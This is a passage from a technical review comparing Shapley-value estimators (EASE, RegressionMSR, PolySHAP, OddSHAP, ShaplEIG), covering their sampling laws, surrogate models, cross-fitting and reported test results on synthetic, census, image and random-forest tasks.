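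### The best law follows the residuals

Without a surrogate, the best law draws each subset in proportion to the size of its term in the sum. With one, the residual takes the place of the value. For all p effects together, the best probability q(U) is proportional to

|v(U) − h(U)| / [C(p,|U|) × √(|U| × (p−|U|))]

In the example, the sum of scores predicts {X3} and {X1, X2} exactly and is off by 0.1875 for the other four subsets. The best sampling distribution gives the first two subsets probability 0 and each of the other four probability 1/4, which lowers V by a third.

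As before, the best law requires the answer, because computing a residual takes an evaluation of v(U). A pilot run cannot estimate a separate probability for each of a billion subsets either. Liu and colleagues therefore let the probability depend only on subset size, which leaves p−1 numbers to learn. Let R(s) be the root mean square residual among subsets of size s. The best law of this kind draws size s with probability proportional to

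R(s) / √(s × (p−s))

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, the rule of sampling most heavily from the groups that vary most. If R(s) is the same for every size, it gives the compromise between equal sizes and the KernelSHAP law described in the previous section.

The middle column of the table shows the drawback of this restriction. A law based on size has to draw {X1} and {X3} equally often, even though {X1} has a large residual and {X3} has none. In this example, such a law does no better than equal sizes once the surrogate is a sum of scores. SHAFF's law can give the two subsets different probabilities because it depends on which variables they contain, although it does not target the residuals.

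### The EASE algorithm

EASE has five steps:

1. Spend 20 percent of the evaluations on a pilot sample, drawing size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s × (p−s)).
2. Fit a surrogate to the pilot values, estimate R(s) from its residuals, and update the law. Repeat this three times, because the best surrogate depends on the law and the best law on the surrogate.
3. Mix in a tiny share of the starting law, so that no size has a probability of zero.
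4. Draw the remaining subsets from the resulting law.
5. Split all the draws, including the pilot, into two halves. Fit a surrogate to each half, use the other half to correct it, and average the two corrected estimates.

Step 5 is called cross-fitting. It is needed because a surrogate fits its own training subsets too well, so residuals computed on them would be too small and the correction too weak. For each draw, the correction uses the probability with which the program actually drew it, whether in the pilot or later.

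This reuse of the pilot introduces a bias, though probably a very small one, and Liu and colleagues describe it as free of bias. The bias arises because the pilot values influence the later draws, which in turn help to fit the surrogate that the pilot draws correct.

The share in step 3 is only one part in a hundred million. This avoids division by zero but hardly limits the importance weights, unlike the defensive mixture described earlier. A larger share would make sense when the pilot is small. For example, with 15 variables and 500 evaluations, the pilot has only about seven draws for each subset size.

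The main version of EASE uses a surrogate with a constant, a score for each variable, and two terms that depend only on subset size, log(1+|U|) and (|U|/p)². The surrogate's Shapley values are easy to compute because the size terms give every variable an equal share. A richer version has a separate score for each variable at each subset size, so the number of coefficients grows with p².

Unlike most methods, EASE fits the surrogate by minimising an estimate of V itself, so residuals with larger importance weights count for more.

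### Where EASE helps and where it hardly matters

Liu and colleagues first tested EASE on synthetic value functions with 40 variables. Each function is a sum of random amounts, each counted only when a particular set of variables is present. These sets include all the single variables and pairs, plus 1,600 larger sets chosen at random. The exact Shapley values are known because each amount is split equally among the variables in its set.

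In one comparison, EASE used the same type of surrogate as each of three competitors in turn. When single variables and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variance of the random amounts, EASE had a lower error than each competitor at every budget. Its lead over RegressionMSR, the most similar method, narrowed as this share rose to a half and then three quarters. In another comparison with more than a dozen estimators, the two versions of EASE had the lowest average errors for Shapley values.

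Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 and 160 variables and the same total of 160,000 evaluations. EASE stayed ahead, but the richer version fell behind the simple one because it had fewer evaluations for each coefficient. Each setting used a single random function, so the results are little evidence of how performance varies between functions.

The other six tests use real data, with up to 200 evaluations per variable. Two of them treat the 50 US states as the variables and measure how much each state's census records help predict which Pennsylvanians earn more than $50,000. Each evaluation fits a new model to 500 records from every state in the subset and tests it on 1,000 people in Pennsylvania. These two tests differ only in the type of model. Another test identifies which of 16 patches of an image led to its classification. The last three explain single predictions by random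 forests with 30, 79 and 101 variables.

The simple version of EASE had the lowest error over most of the budget range in all six tests. Its lead was clear in the two census tests and the image test. In the three random-forest tests it was still the most accurate at the largest budget, but RegressionMSR came close. Pilot shares of 10, 20 and 40 percent gave final errors within about 9 percent of one another, while a 5 percent pilot gave errors 10 to 17 percent higher than the best of these. Evaluating the subsets took most of the running time in the three tests for which Liu and colleagues report it.

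They explain the uneven gains by how far the learned distribution over subset sizes moved from uniform. In the census test with logistic regression, 46 percent of the draws would have to move to another subset size to turn one distribution into the other. In the random-forest tests, only 6 or 7 percent would.

We can roughly estimate from these figures how much the learned law reduced V. For a given surrogate, switching from equal probabilities for all subset sizes to the best law based on size divides V by about 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the best size probabilities divided by their mean. If the learned law is close to the best one, it lowers V by at least 45 percent in the census test, but probably by only 2 or 3 percent in the random-forest tests.

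The second result implies that the residuals must be larger for middle-sized subsets. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the residuals are about equally large at every size, but by their formula equal residuals would have left the law unchanged, and it moved towards equal sizes. The practical conclusion is the same, since equal sizes were already close to the best law of this type.

A simpler reason that a good surrogate leaves little to gain from a better sampling law is that V is already small. If the surrogate makes every residual ten times smaller, V falls by a factor of 100 under any sampling law, and the best law can remove only a fraction of what remains. It is also unclear from the tests how much of EASE's lead comes from its sampling law, because EASE also fits its surrogate with different weights and no experiment separates the two changes.

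### Better surrogates with a fixed law

RegressionMSR uses the same corrected estimate, but it draws subsets from a fixed distribution and focuses on improving the surrogate. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits boosted trees to the sampled subset values. Each tree splits on whether a variable is in the subset, and a fast algorithm computes the exact Shapley values of the fitted trees. If a sum of scores replaces the trees and there is no cross-fitting, the correction is exactly zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

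Across eight data sets, the average error of RegressionMSR was up to 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP and up to 11 times lower than that of random orderings. With few evaluations, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP because trees need enough data to fit well. Its extra computation is fitting the trees, which takes time proportional to K × p for each tree.

The correction seems worth keeping for Shapley values. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) confirm that it reliably improves estimates for single variables, although it can worsen estimates of interactions among several variables.

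PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, extends the KernelSHAP regression with terms for groups of variables. Each term counts only when the subset contains its whole group, and PolySHAP divides its coefficient equally among the group's members. With the right weights, solving this regression gives the correct Shapley values whichever groups the analyst includes, so it needs no separate correction. Pairing already has the same effect as including all the two-variable terms, so PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes groups of three.

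The number of such groups grows from 455 with 15 variables to 161,700 with 100. K must exceed the number of coefficients, and solving the regression takes time proportional to K times the square of that number. With 60 or more variables, PolySHAP can include only a small selection of the groups, and the gains in accuracy were modest.

OddSHAP, from a later paper by Fumagalli and colleagues, selects the groups automatically:

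1. Draw subsets in complementary pairs, with all sizes equally likely.
2. Fit boosted trees to the subset values.
3. Find the strongest interactions in the trees that involve an odd number of variables. Only these can affect the Shapley values, for the reason that pairing helps.
4. Fit a regression with a term for each variable and each selected interaction, using one coefficient for every ten evaluations.

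The trees only select the terms, so a poor tree model makes the estimates less precise without introducing a lasting bias. But with fewer than ten evaluations per variable, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values without correction.

The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of Leverage SHAP's, at roughly 75 to 115 evaluations per variable.

| Test | Variables | PolySHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
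|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 14 | 104% | 40% | 60% |
| House prices | 15 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Image patches | 16 | 109% | 29% | 37% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 125% | 938% | 13% |
| Health survey | 79 | – | 39% | 9% |
| Crime rates | 101 | – | 75% | 17% |

All these methods drew their subsets in pairs with equal probabilities for each size, so the differences come from the surrogates. These differences range from a thousandfold improvement to a ninefold loss. No sampling law based on size made nearly as much difference in the tests of EASE.

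No surrogate is best on every test. RegressionMSR did best on text and images, but its error on the breast-cancer data was more than nine times that of the plain sum of scores. Tree surrogates may also have an advantage in the tests on tabular data, because the models being explained there are also made of trees. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tests, 1.5 compared with 2.6 for RegressionMSR.

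OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of K, because the number of coefficients rises with the number of draws. At 10,000 evaluations the regression takes about 5 billion steps, which is manageable. For larger numbers of evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions. Liu and colleagues do not list OddSHAP among EASE's competitors, so it is unclear how the two methods compare. Combining OddSHAP's surrogate with a learned sampling law would be a natural next step.

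### Choosing one subset at a time

EASE learns its sampling distribution once and then keeps it, whereas *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each subset based on all the earlier ones. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of every subset and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The Gaussian process assumes that two subsets have similar values if they differ in few variables, and it learns from the data how much each variable affects this similarity.

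The Shapley values are weighted sums of the subset values, so the Gaussian process also gives their joint uncertainty. ShaplEIG starts with p+1 random subsets. It then repeatedly evaluates the candidate subset with the highest expected information gain, which is the one expected to reduce this uncertainty most, and refits the Gaussian process.

For fixed similarity weights, the uncertainty depends only on which subsets the program has evaluated, not on the values it found. Earlier results influence the choice of the next subset only by changing the weights. Even so, the method can distinguish {X1} from {X3}, which EASE cannot do. It chooses subsets instead of drawing them at random, so it uses no importance weights. The estimates can be biased until it has evaluated every subset, at which point they are exact.

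Rundel and colleagues ran 15 tests with 8 to 101 variables and at most 512 evaluations, a much smaller budget than most of the studies above used. In every test, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, random orderings and RegressionMSR, except over short stretches of the budget range.

They also kept the Gaussian process and changed only how they chose subsets. Drawing every subset size equally often sometimes came close to ShaplEIG but was less accurate overall. Picking the subset with the most uncertain value often did worse than picking at random, because an uncertain value may have little effect on the Shapley values. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the choice of subsets matters even with a good surrogate. In the largest tests, however, ShaplEIG was slightly behind the simpler choices for roughly the first 100 steps.

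The method's drawback is its computing time. Refitting the Gaussian process takes up to about two minutes per step with 16 or fewer variables, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. At two minutes a step, 500 evaluations would add about 17 hours. For the larger problems, Rundel and colleagues refit only at scheduled steps. ShaplEIG therefore suits problems where a single evaluation, such as retraining a large model or running a slow simulator, takes minutes or hours.

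### What carries over to Shapley effects

None of these five methods has a published test on variance-based Shapley effects. RegressionMSR, PolySHAP and OddSHAP were tested on explaining single predictions, and EASE was also tested on synthetic functions and the value of training data. ShaplEIG comes closest, because three of its tests measure how much each of 8 to 10 variables adds to a model's predictive performance over a whole data set. Rundel and colleagues mention variance-based sensitivity analysis as a possible use but do not try it.

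The tests also treat each subset value as exact. If every evaluation has its own random error, the residuals include noise that no surrogate can predict, so V cannot fall below a certain level.

EASE may do well on explained variance because, with correlated inputs, the first few variables in a subset explain most of the variance and later ones add little. The census tests probably follow a similar pattern, since the first few states' records should improve a model more than the last few.

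In the earlier example with 15 inputs, where every pair has a correlation of 0.5, a subset's value depends only on its size. The plain sum of scores is off by as much as 0.6, but a surrogate with EASE's two size terms can predict every value to within about 0.014, which would leave very little for any sampling law to improve. Real inputs are less symmetrical, but adding the two terms takes no extra evaluations.
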